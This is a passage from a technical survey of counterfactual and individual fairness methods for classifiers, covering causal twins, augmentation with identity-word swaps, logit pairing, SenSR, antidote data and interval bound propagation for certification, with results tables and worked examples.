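They propose two ways to train for this. CAL minimises the worst loss they can find in the set. CAPIFY adds penalties to the usual loss. One penalty is the loss on the worst-classified twin, computed with the original's label, which is similar to augmented training. The others penalise outputs that change quickly or unevenly around a person.

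Ehyaei and colleagues compared these with ordinary training, ordinary adversarial training (which attacks the features without a causal model) and two other methods. Of those two, LLR smooths the loss around each input, and Ross and colleagues' method is designed to give people who are refused a realistic way to get approved. The table shows each method's accuracy and the share of people whose label differs from a twin's, from experiments with 100 random seeds. The Adult dataset contains census records, COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and Loan is partly synthetic.

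| Training | Adult: accuracy | Adult: twin differs | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: twin differs | Loan: accuracy | Loan: twin differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 18% | 68% | 17% | 85% | 35% |
| Adversarial | 80% | 18% | 68% | 14% | 81% | 27% |
| CAL | 80% | 18% | 67% | 10% | 67% | 26% |
| CAPIFY | 78% | 3% | 63% | 1% | 70% | 22% |
| LLR | 76% | 19% | 62% | 32% | 69% | 26% |
| Ross | 68% | 8% | 62% | 16% | 83% | 38% |

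CAPIFY treated the fewest people differently from a twin in all three datasets. On Adult it removed most of the unfairness and lost two points of accuracy. On Loan it lost 15 points and still treated 22% of people differently from a twin. On a synthetic dataset with nonlinear causes, its accuracy was 45%, against 71% for ordinary training, while the share of people treated differently from a twin fell only from 54% to 36%. Ehyaei and colleagues describe CAPIFY's accuracy as slightly lower than that of ordinary training, which fits the results on Adult and perhaps COMPAS, but not the others.

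CAL used the right perturbation set, one that included people's counterfactual twins, but on Adult it did not change how often people were treated differently from a twin. On a synthetic dataset with linear causal relationships, it treated 90% of people differently from a twin, compared with 43% for ordinary training. Including the twins in the set therefore does not help much unless the training method can also find and reduce the highest loss in the set.

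None of these methods produces a certificate. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties do not guarantee a fair classifier. They also describe a repair that needs no retraining. It works when the attribute has two values, and it approves any refused applicant whose twin the classifier approves. This makes the classifier exactly counterfactually fair under the causal model, though people close to the twins may still get different decisions.

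### When the causal model is wrong

All these guarantees depend on equations that cannot be fully checked against data. Kusner and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same observations, even experimental ones.

The lender's example shows how. Suppose *U* follows a bell curve centred on 0, and a new equation replaces the original, giving *X* = *U* when *A* = 0 and *X* = 2 − *U* when *A* = 1. Because the curve is symmetric, the ratings in each group have the same distribution as before. No one could tell the two equations apart, even by assigning *A* at random in an experiment. But under the new equation, an applicant with *X* = 3 and *A* = 1 has *U* = −1, so the twin's rating is −1 instead of 1.

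A more familiar problem is unmeasured confounding, in which a hidden cause affects two variables and distorts the apparent effect of one on the other. Suppose people with *A* = 1 more often live in prosperous regions, and living there also raises ratings. Of the average gap of two points between the groups, one point might then come from the attribute and one from the region. An applicant with *X* = 2.5 and *A* = 1 would have a twin with a rating of 1.5, since changing the attribute does not move anyone to another region. The lender believes the rule based on *X* − 2*A* is counterfactually fair, but it refuses the applicant and approves the twin.

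Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, estimate how unfair a predictor could be under a given amount of confounding. They first train a predictor that is counterfactually fair under a causal model in which the background factors behind different features are independent. They then let those factors be correlated, up to a chosen limit, and refit the causal model. They use the refitted model to generate new twins, and measure unfairness as the average squared difference between the predictions for people and for their new twins. When several pairs of factors can be correlated, they search for the correlations that make this difference largest.

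They applied the method to the law students and to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, predicting health from three measures of job satisfaction. In both cases unfairness rose quickly as the limit moved away from zero, levelled off, then rose again near the extreme. With the law students, negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones.

Throughout, the fair predictor scored better than two ordinary predictors, one with access to race and one without. But Kilbertus and colleagues scored the fair predictor by how much its predictions changed between people and their twins, and the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's. The result shows that confounding changed the fair predictor's output less than switching to an ordinary predictor would, but it does not show how the ordinary predictors would treat twins.

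Other researchers try to report the uncertainty instead of making assumptions that remove it. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculate upper and lower bounds on counterfactual unfairness because the available data and causal knowledge often cannot determine a single value. They apply the method to COMPAS risk scores with respect to race, age and sex. Valério et al. (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, address doubt about which variables affect which. They repeatedly infer causal graphs from resampled data, keep those consistent with expert knowledge, and give a confidence interval for a classifier's unfairness across the remaining graphs.

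Neural networks can learn the causal equations from data, but estimating the background factors, the first step of the calculation, remains difficult. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) points out that errors in this step can make the computed twins inconsistent with the causal graph. In *Causal Fair Metric* (2023), Ehyaei proposes learning the distance between people directly when no causal model is available.

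Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, rely entirely on correlations instead of causes. They train a second model to predict the protected attribute, much as the fAux test does, and raise an alarm when the features that reveal the attribute also drive the decision. They accept some false alarms. For example, the method would flag the lender's rule based on *X* − 2*A*, because it adds up the features' influences without letting them cancel.

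They argue that it will not miss real violations as long as the second model captures the correlations correctly. That seems too strong, because a hidden cause can offset a real effect of the attribute. For example, if *A* = 1 raised each person's rating by two points, but people with *A* = 1 tended to live in poorer regions that lowered their ratings by two points, the ratings would not correlate with *A*.

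### Swapping words in a text

Texts rarely come with a causal model. Garg and colleagues therefore define a narrower condition, counterfactual token fairness, for classifiers that score texts. (A token is a word or other unit of text that the classifier processes.) Start with a list of identity words. For a text *x*, let Φ(*x*) be the set of texts obtained by choosing two words from the list, at least one of which appears in *x*, and exchanging them wherever they occur. A classifier *f* satisfies the condition with tolerance ε if

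$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x' \in \Phi(x).$$

This criterion compares scores instead of labels, so if the tolerance is small, a classifier can fail it on two texts that it labels the same, such as the sentences about Muslims and Christians.

Despite its name, the condition is closer to an attribute swap than to counterfactual fairness in the causal sense. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". Replacing "Christians" with "Jews" in the first sentence gives "Jews go to church". A causal counterfactual would also change "church" to "temple", because that word depends on the religion. The word "church" has the same role as the rating *X* in the lender's example.

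Swapping one identity term for another, even perfectly, may produce a text that deserves a different label. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. One example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", since only the first is a common insult on internet forums. Such pairs also arise when a comment uses a stereotype about one group that has no equivalent for another. Forcing a classifier to score both texts equally can harm the more vulnerable group, because the classifier may stop flagging the insult.

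Their definition can accommodate this by leaving asymmetric pairs out of Φ(*x*), but someone has to identify them. As a rough guide, Garg and colleagues suggest treating harmless and toxic comments differently. Most exchanges of identity words should leave a harmless comment harmless, but most will remove the toxicity of a comment that is toxic only because it attacks a particular group. Requiring equal scores is therefore safer for harmless comments. The guide sometimes fails, as when replacing "straight" with "gay" turns the harmless comment "That's so straight" into an insult.

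### The objection to treating race as a switch

Both swaps and twins assume that it makes sense to change someone's race and ask what happens. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it does not, and rejects the idea that one can detect discrimination by comparing two people who are identical except for race. The objection is conceptual rather than practical. If race is socially constructed, a racial category consists of a history and a set of social relations, so nothing is left to switch once everything else stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking for the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay, apart from each country's history, institutions and language.

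The objection also applies to audit studies, which send employers matching applications from people of different races. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known experiment in which researchers randomly put white- or Black-sounding names on résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audit studies are valuable but denies that they isolate the effect of race. Because of segregation and the neglect of Black schools, for instance, an employer may read the same high-school diploma differently on a Black applicant's résumé, so two résumés with the same words do not present the same qualifications. On this account, people recognise the result as discrimination because they already hold a view about how employers ought to treat the two applicants.

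Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They regard "changing race" as shorthand for a combination of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all together is not. This supports treating race and sex as causes, but the developer must still decide which specific changes to include.

For text, the reply is more direct, since Garg and colleagues point out that they change identity words in a comment, not people's identities. Anyone can replace "gay" with "straight" and run the classifier again, and what this swap means does not depend on a theory of sexual orientation.

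Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, makes a similar case for audit studies, which on this account change a signal of race and not race itself. A candidate who missed out on a job presumably wants to know whether the employer reacted to what her application revealed, not whether she would have got the job after a whole life as a member of another race. An attribute swap tests for that reaction. Kusner's counterfactual fairness does concern the whole life, because it recomputes everything the attribute has influenced, so Kohler-Hausmann's objection has much more force against it.

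However, the reply does not fully answer the objection, even for texts. Weinberger concedes that whether something counts as a signal of race depends partly on social and moral questions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that researchers commonly define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race and equate that with discrimination, so a great deal depends on whether the two are equivalent. Asymmetric counterfactuals raise the same difficulty as the diploma, because replacing one identity word can change what the rest of the sentence means. Two comments that differ in a single word may therefore not be alike in the way that fairness requires.

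Mossé and colleagues accept that race is socially constructed but think that causal models can still represent it. They treat race as a summary of more detailed features, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. Changing race then means changing some of those features, and whoever builds the model must specify which ones. On a résumé, these features might include the name "Jamal" and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university. A developer who swaps only the name treats the degree as a separate qualification, while one who considers it part of the racial signal would change both. These choices produce different perturbation sets, and a classifier could be certified on one but not the other.

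## Augmented training: adding altered examples

The simplest form of augmented training adds copies of training comments, each with one identity word swapped for another from a list. Researchers usually call this counterfactual data augmentation, although the copies are attribute swaps, not counterfactuals in the causal sense.

The copies weaken the statistical link between a word and a label. Suppose a dataset has "gay" in 60 toxic and 40 harmless comments, and "straight" in 5 toxic and 95 harmless ones. The word "gay" alone is then good evidence of toxicity. If the developer adds a swapped copy of every comment, each word appears in 65 toxic and 135 harmless comments that are otherwise identical. The choice between the two words no longer predicts the label, so the classifier can lower its loss only by using the rest of the sentence.

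This works less well when the list is long and each comment gets only one random swap. With 35 words, a comment about another group has a 1 in 34 chance of producing a copy that contains "gay", so the original comments still dominate. The result also depends on whether the training data keeps the originals. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package for fairness in language processing, offers a two-sided version that keeps them and a one-sided version that discards them. In the two-word example, discarding them would only move the negative association from "gay" to "straight".

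### Writing plausible copies

Automatic swaps often go wrong. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, tried four ways of generating them from 2,649 Dutch posts and a list of 85 group terms:

- A language model chose both the word to replace and its replacement.
- A language model chose the replacement from the list.
- A dictionary supplied replacements of the same category and part of speech.
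- A program tried every term and kept the sentences that GPT-2, an older language model, rated at least as probable as the original.

The last method should turn a sentence telling Moroccans to go back to their country into one about Turks, but not one about Germans, since people rarely say this about Germans. Such a filter could exclude some asymmetric counterfactuals, which are pairs that should have different labels. In practice, it let through "coming out as young" and many errors in Dutch adjective endings. The dictionary turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina".

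Training on the copies still raised accuracy from 75% to between 77% and 79%, and Bauer and colleagues report better counterfactual token fairness on average. The classifiers also flagged fewer posts as offensive. They correctly classified 81% to 84% of the acceptable posts, up from 72%, but only about 80% of the offensive ones, down from 91%.

An altered copy can read fluently and still be a poor training example. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a language model picks the most natural replacement from a list. For "the young researcher", its instructions give "senior" as the best choice, not "geezer" or "wrinkled". But a senior researcher is usually someone of higher rank, so this copy changes a qualification as well as an age.

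### Searching for discriminatory samples

Many swapped copies add nothing to training because the classifier already treats them like the originals. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for discriminatory samples, inputs whose predicted label changes when some attribute is swapped, and retrain on those. Their algorithm, Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), uses the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with each feature.

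The first phase, called global generation, looks for discriminatory samples in varied parts of the data:

1. Take a record and try every attribute swap. If one changes the label, the record is a discriminatory sample and the search stops.
2. Otherwise, choose the swapped version whose score differs most from the record's.
3. Compute the gradient for both versions. Wherever the two gradients agree in sign on an unprotected feature, move that feature one unit in the direction that raises the loss, in both versions alike.
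4. Bring any impossible value back into range and return to step 1, for at most ten rounds.

Step 3 tends to push both versions towards the decision boundary. Since their scores differ, one may cross it first, and the swap then changes the label.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a man in the Adult census records and a network that predicts whether he earns more than $50,000. At first, changing his gender does not change the prediction. After the search alters five other entries, including raising his weekly hours from 40 to 41, the network gives different predictions for him and an otherwise identical woman. One of the five changes replaced a missing country of origin with the last country on the list, only because the code for "missing" was outside the permitted range.

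The second phase, local generation, looks for further discriminatory samples around each one already found. The two labels must now stay different, so the search is more likely to pick features with little influence on the output. It adds up the sizes of the two gradients for each feature and picks features with probability inversely proportional to that total. It then moves the chosen feature up or down at random. In the census example, weekly hours had a 61% chance of being picked, and moving them back to 40 gave another discriminatory sample.

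For age in the census data, the two phases found 256,980 discriminatory samples. AEQUITAS, an earlier tool that searches without gradients, found 6,045.

For text, the search replaces words with similar ones instead of changing numbers. The replacements can be odd. In a test for ethnic bias, the search replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies", which names a different group.

Zhang and colleagues took a random 5% of the discriminatory samples found, added them to the classifier's training data, and retrained it. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. They then estimated the share of discriminatory samples among randomly generated records. SG, the other tool in the comparison, approximates the classifier with a decision tree and solves for inputs that follow different branches.

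| Dataset and attribute | Before | After ADF | After SG | After AEQUITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 10.88% | 2.26% | 2.41% | 4.03% |
| Census, race | 9.75% | 6.15% | 6.89% | 7.05% |
| Census, gender | 3.14% | 1.65% | 1.90% | 2.33% |
| Bank marketing, age | 4.60% | 1.19% | 2.04% | 1.68% |
| Credit, age | 27.93% | 12.05% | 13.19% | 13.91% |
| Credit, gender | 7.68% | 3.93% | 4.66% | 4.58% |

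Retraining on ADF's samples reduced the rate by 57% on average, compared with 45% for AEQUITAS and 49% for SG. ADF had found about 25 times as many discriminatory samples as AEQUITAS, but the resulting classifier was only moderately fairer. On text, retraining on ADF's samples did about as well as certified training.

Li, Xia and Liu (2023) point out in *Learning Antidote Data to Individual Unfairness* that deleting the protected column would give a perfect result on this kind of test. The table therefore shows that retraining improves the original classifier, but not that it works better than simply deleting the column.

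*MAFT* (2024) later adapted the two phases of the search to classifiers whose internal workings are hidden. According to *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), ADF and similar methods often fail to produce natural examples, and a newer tool, LIMI, uses a generative model to address this problem.

### Penalising the difference within a pair

Plain augmentation computes a separate loss for each copy and never compares it with the original. Logit pairing, which Garg and colleagues adapted from research on adversarial examples, makes the comparison directly. A classifier *f* first computes an unbounded number, the logit *g(x)*, and then converts it into a score between 0 and 1. A score *p* corresponds to a logit of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Logit pairing minimises

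$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,|g(x) - g(x')|,$$

where *J* is the usual loss, *y* is the correct label of *x*, *x′* is a random swap of *x*, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. To save computation, training uses one random swap per comment.

The original scores of 0.98 for "Some people are gay" and 0.02 for "Some people are straight" correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9. With λ = 5, this pair adds a penalty of 39, ten times the ordinary loss on the first sentence. The pair about Muslims and Christians adds about 15, although the classifier already gives both sentences the same label.

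Garg and colleagues compared logit pairing with augmentation and with blindness, which replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder. They used 35 identity words in training and kept 15 terms for testing. The table gives the average difference in score between a text and its swaps, over ten training runs. The real comments came from a different forum than the training data and had at most ten words or other tokens. The synthetic sentences follow templates in which the identity word should never affect the label.

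| Training | Real non-toxic comments | Synthetic non-toxic | Synthetic toxic | Real non-toxic, new identity words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.061 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

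Augmentation barely improved fairness on real non-toxic comments and worsened it on synthetic ones. It lowered the toxicity score of "Some people are gay" only from 0.98 to 0.82, so the classifier still flagged the sentence. With strong logit pairing, that sentence and its versions with "straight", "Jewish", "Muslim" and "Christian" all scored 0.13 or 0.14. Blindness removed the inequality between the "gay" and "straight" versions by scoring both at 0.61, so the classifier flagged both.

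None of the methods noticeably reduced the classifier's overall ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones. But among comments with identity words, the methods that most narrowed the score gaps led the classifier to correctly identify more of the harmless comments and fewer of the toxic ones.

Garg and colleagues examined this drawback by comparing the strongest logit pairing with ordinary training on toxic comments. Logit pairing misclassified 83 comments that ordinary training had classified correctly, and corrected 20 that it had misclassified. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals, and none of the 20 did. A classifier that ignores which group a comment names will miss an insult that depends on the group. Asymmetry does not explain the other 56 new errors, about two thirds of the total.

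Restricting the penalty to non-toxic comments did not protect the asymmetric cases. With λ = 1, the average score gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Strong logit pairing made the embeddings of different identity words (the lists of numbers that represent them) nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.25 under ordinary training. This is probably why the gap shrank, since a network that represents "gay" and "straight" almost identically can hardly tell them apart in an insult.

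The effects on group fairness were mixed. Strong logit pairing halved the average difference between identity groups in how often the classifier recognised harmless comments, from 0.084 to 0.041, but increased the corresponding difference for toxic comments from 0.082 to 0.112. Augmentation reduced the difference for harmless comments to 0.065 and left the one for toxic comments almost unchanged.

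### Replication and longer word lists

In *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, Zeng, Hedgecock and other students at Carleton College repeated the experiment with a public set of forum comments in place of Garg's private one. They found the same general trends, but augmentation did better than in the original and logit pairing did worse. With a large λ, logit pairing brought the score gap close to zero mostly by classifying comments as non-toxic. The penalty allows this because it falls as the two scores get closer, whether or not they are correct.

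The students added every possible swap of each comment, while Garg and colleagues did not specify how many they used. When the students added only one random swap per comment, augmentation reduced the gap less on the training words. Garg's weak result for augmentation may be partly due to too few copies. Some of the students' swaps made no sense, such as "transgender car" in place of "black car".

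How much augmentation helps also depends on the choice of words. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2022) started with ten known pairs, such as "man" and "woman", used word embeddings to find many more, and measured score gaps over the longer list. Across toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments combined, augmentation with the ten pairs left the average gap almost unchanged (0.0084 before, 0.0086 after), while augmentation with the longer list reduced it to 0.0045. On a second dataset, of posts from a white supremacist forum, the short list reduced the gap a little and the longer list reduced it more.

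Logit pairing with the longer list reduced the average gap on the Wikipedia comments to 0.0008, but it also lowered the share of toxic comments that the classifier recognised from 83% to 73%. Augmentation with the same list raised that share to 85%. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, includes logit pairing in its Model Remediation Library, but developers who use it should check for this drop in detection.

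These results fit Garg's finding about new identity words, on which the best method reduced the gap only from 0.091 to 0.076. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes a similar pattern in speech recognition, where augmentation improved recognition only for the accents it included, and one model made more errors on some accents. The survey also describes an attempt to reduce accent bias by converting recordings to new voices while keeping each speaker's accent. This added speakers to an underrepresented group without swapping one accent for another.

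### Training on the worst alteration

A word list cannot cover every name that suggests a gender or an ethnic group. In *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) use examples to learn which differences to ignore. Their method, SenSR, treats inputs as points in space and identifies sensitive directions, along which comparable inputs differ. For names, they found the 50 directions that best captured the variation among the word embeddings of popular baby names in New York City. Their fair metric measures the distance between two inputs but leaves out differences along these directions.

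Training then repeats three steps:

1. For each example *x* with label *y*, an attack looks for an altered input *x′* that makes the loss minus γ*d*(*x*, *x′*)² as large as possible. Here *d* is the fair metric, and γ is a price on distance.
2. The algorithm raises γ if the altered inputs have moved too far on average, and lowers it if they have moved less than a set budget allows.
3. The classifier's parameters change to lower the loss on the altered inputs, which keep the original labels.

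The attack can move an input along the sensitive directions without penalty but incurs a penalty for any other change. Unlike plain augmentation, it finds new alterations as the classifier improves.

In one test, a classifier rated words as positive or negative. Names should be neutral, but after ordinary training the classifier rated names common among white Americans more favourably than names common among African Americans. The table gives average differences in logit, and the difference between "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food".

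| Training | Accuracy | Race | Gender | Cuisine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| SenSR, baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, names used in the test | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

Learning the metric from the test names improved results on those names but worsened them on food. Yurochkin and colleagues call this fairness overfitting. It resembles the failure of augmentation on identity words outside the training list.

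On the Adult census records, SenSR gave the same prediction for 93% of people when "husband" and "wife" were swapped, compared with 85% under ordinary training, but balanced accuracy fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. A simpler method, which removes the sensitive directions from the data before training, gave fully consistent predictions when gender and race changed and kept balanced accuracy at 82.7%. It reached only 87% consistency when "husband" and "wife" were swapped, so SenSR's advantage was on a feature related to gender rather than on gender itself.

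Yurochkin and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the extra loss an attack can cause on the available data is close to what it could cause in the whole population. This result concerns average loss, so it does not guarantee that any particular person would get the same decision after a change. Part of the possible error comes from mistakes in the learned metric, and adding more people to the data does not reduce it unless the metric also improves.

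### Generating realistic people

Li and colleagues object that attacks like SenSR's can produce training examples of people who could not exist. If age is the protected attribute, the altered data may include a ten-year-old with a doctorate. If the attack treats education as a continuous quantity, it may produce someone with half a bachelor's degree and half a doctorate.

"Learning Antidote Data to Individual Unfairness" generates additional training examples, called antidote data. It treats two people as comparable if they have the same correct label, differ in at most a set number of categories, and have numerical features within a set distance of each other. Their protected attributes may differ in any way. One neural network generates a comparable person with chosen protected attributes, while a second learns to distinguish generated pairs from real comparable pairs. Training the two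 against each other encourages the first to produce realistic examples. A final check discards any generated person who does not meet the definition, and the rest receive the original person's label.

On the Adult data, a neural network with ordinary training gave comparable high earners predicted probabilities that differed by 33.2 percentage points on average. Adding antidote data equal to 44.5% of the original data reduced this gap to 26.1 points. Adding random comparable people, in a quantity five times the size of the original data, reduced it only to 27.9. A version that trained on the worst antidote example for each person reduced it to 17.5, while the gap for SenSR and two related methods was between 27.9 and 32.5. The antidote methods left the classifier's ability to rank people by income almost unchanged.

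Here, deleting the protected attributes reduced the difference by less than one point, because comparable people can also differ slightly in other features. Antidote data therefore addresses a broader kind of unfairness than ADF's test does, although the result depends on the developer's thresholds for comparability.

### What confounding does to the copies

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) give an example of confounding in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*: where a person lives may influence both race and education. A model that predicts income may use the resulting correlation and treat racial groups differently.

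Adding copies of each record, one for every other race, removes the correlation between race and everything else in the training data. The link between location and education remains, so the classifier can still use education or a postcode. In the lender's example, training on swapped copies would favour the rule that uses only the rating *X*, which lets applicants with *A* = 1 keep their advantage.

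A generator that learns from confounded data what realistic copies look like may also learn that a change of race goes with a change of education, even if race has no effect on education. Li's thresholds limit how large that change can be. Reddy and colleagues note that generative models have difficulty separating correlated features, and they trained their own generators only on examples without the correlation.

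One study tested several kinds of augmentation on images of handwritten digits. In the training images, each digit nearly always came with the same colour or texture, but in the test images it did not. The generators changed the digit and kept the other features the same.

| Training | Accuracy, coloured digits | Accuracy, textured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.8% | 41.8% |
| CutMix (pastes in patches of other images) | 43.7% | 16.6% |
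| AugMix (blends distorted versions) | 73.0% | 36.6% |
| Generated by an adversarial network | 61.3% | 17.5% |
| Generated by a diffusion model | 80.3% | 62.7% |
| Repeating examples without the correlation | 75.4% | 45.5% |

CutMix probably did badly because each patch keeps its original combination of shape and colour. The two generators were meant to make the same change, yet one did worse than ordinary training and the other did best, so the quality of the copies mattered a lot. Repeating the few examples that lacked the correlation worked better than every augmentation except the diffusion model. These tests measured accuracy on digits, not fairness to people, but they show that altered copies can make a classifier worse.

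### Why augmentation gives no guarantee

Augmented training lowers the average loss on the examples it includes. A classifier with a low average loss can still fail on individual examples, and the low average doesn't guarantee anything about examples outside the training data. For example, Garg's augmented classifier flagged "Some people are gay" but passed "Some people are straight", even though both "gay" and "straight" were on its training list.

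Testing every listed swap can show whether any of them changes a model's output for one comment, but not for all possible inputs. The datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ different records. ADF reached a discriminatory rate of 2.26% for age in the census data. At that rate, the smallest set of possible records would include more than 200,000 discriminatory ones.

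A model can pass every random test and still discriminate on many records. Suppose a developer checks a million random records and finds no discriminatory ones. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, the largest set could still contain about 12 billion discriminatory records.

Blindness guarantees the same output when one listed word is swapped for another, because both become the same placeholder. Since the word is hidden, the guarantee also applies to insults that depend on it. Guaranteeing consistent output from a classifier that receives the word requires a bound on its output over the whole perturbation set.

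## Certified training: minimising a proven bound

A developer may be able to guarantee that a classifier treats one comment consistently without using a bound. If the comment has a single slot for a country name and the list holds 160 names, running the classifier on all 160 versions shows whether it treats them the same. This check never rejects a classifier that is consistent on that comment.

Zhang and colleagues look for discriminatory samples this way. They report that the computation required is proportional to the number of combinations of protected values, which grows quickly. Three independent slots with 160 names each have about 4.1 million combinations. At an assumed speed of 10,000 texts a second, checking one slot takes a sixtieth of a second and checking three takes about seven minutes. Checking the median film review in the experiments of Jia and colleagues, which has 10³¹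 versions, would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ years.

Zhang's published procedure limits computation by replacing one protected value at a time. With three slots, it tests only 477 altered versions, but it misses any label change that requires changing two country names together.

Exhaustive checking is also slow during training, which goes through the data many times. Running 160 versions of every comment would make training about 160 times slower. In *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023) apply interval bounds to boxes built from a fair metric. They report that a bound takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, however many versions it covers. Jia and colleagues found that each pass through the training data took two to four times as long with interval bounds as in ordinary training. A developer might therefore train with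 a bound even when the finished classifier is quick to check exhaustively. When many words can change at once, or when a continuous feature such as income can vary, exhaustive checking is impossible and a bound is necessary.

### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates lower and upper limits on every activation in the network that hold for every input in the perturbation set.

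Take a harmless comment in which one word can be A, B or C. Their embeddings are (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 2). A small network computes two hidden values, replaces negative ones with zero, and combines them into a logit:

$$h_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad h_2 = 2x_2 - x_1, \qquad g = \max(0,h_1) + \max(0,h_2) - 6.$$

A logit above 0 corresponds to a score above 0.5, so the network labels the comment toxic if *g* is positive.

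| Value | Word A | Word B | Word C | IBP interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| *x*₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| *h*₁ | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 2 |
| *h*₂ | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 to 3 |
| max(0, *h*₁) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| max(0, *h*₂) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 3 |
| *g* | −3 | −5 | −4 | −6 to −1 |

IBP fills in the last column from top to bottom, without running the network on any of the three words.

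**The input box.** For each coordinate *j* of the embedding φ, the limits are the smallest and largest values among the permitted words *w*:

$$\ell_j = \min_w \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_j = \max_w \phi(w)_j.$$

Together these limits form the smallest box that contains all the vectors and has sides parallel to the axes. In a longer text, each replaceable word gets its own box. The amount of computation therefore grows with the length of the text, not with the number of word combinations, so IBP can cover 10³¹ versions of a review.

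**Linear layers.** A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights *a*ⱼ and adds a constant *b*. IBP computes the centre μ and the radius *r* of the result:

$$\mu = \sum_j a_j\,\frac{\ell_j+u_j}{2} + b, \qquad r = \sum_j |a_j|\,\frac{u_j-\ell_j}{2}.$$

The result lies between μ − *r* and μ + *r*. For *h*₁, the inputs have centres 2 and 1.5 and radii 1 and 0.5, so μ = 0.5 and *r* = 1.5. The radius uses the absolute value of each weight because a negative weight reverses the direction of a change without making it smaller.

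**Monotone activations**, such as max(0, *h*), never decrease as their input increases, so applying one to the two ends of an interval gives the two ends of the output interval.

The logit is at most −1, so the score is at most 0.27. This bound is a certificate that the network labels the comment harmless whichever word it contains. The loss on a harmless comment rises with the score, so the loss is at most −ln(1 − 0.27), or about 0.31.

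The true worst case is word A, with a score and a loss of 0.05. The bound is about six times this loss because the upper end of the interval for *g* is the sum of the highest values of *h*₁ and *h*₂, and no word produces both. From the same intervals, IBP also gives a proven limit of 0.27 on the score gap between two versions, which would satisfy counterfactual token fairness with that tolerance. The real gap is 0.04.

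Many text networks also multiply values or divide attention among words, and Jia and colleagues derived rules for both operations. The extreme values of a product occur at the endpoints of the two intervals, so IBP computes the four products of the endpoints and keeps the smallest and largest. If one value lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies between −4 and 8.

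Attention uses the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The share of word *c* is largest when its own number is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

$$u_{\text{share}} = \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{\ell_j}}.$$

The lower limit reverses these choices. If two words each have a number between 0 and 1, either share can reach 0.73. The bounds for later layers then have to cover the case where both shares are 0.73, even though the two must add up to 1. Such errors can grow from one step to the next. Jia and colleagues suggest this is one reason IBP gave weaker results for LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and so perform long chains of calculations.

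### A false alarm

IBP can fail to certify a classifier that treats two words exactly alike. Suppose two identity words have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the score is *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the threshold is 0.5. Both words score 1, so they get the same label.

The smallest box around the two points runs from 0 to 1 in each coordinate. Its centre is (0.5, 0.5) and its radius is 0.5 in each direction, so the score has μ = 1 and *r* = 1. The score interval runs from 0 to 2 and contains the threshold, with scores on both sides, so IBP gives no certificate.

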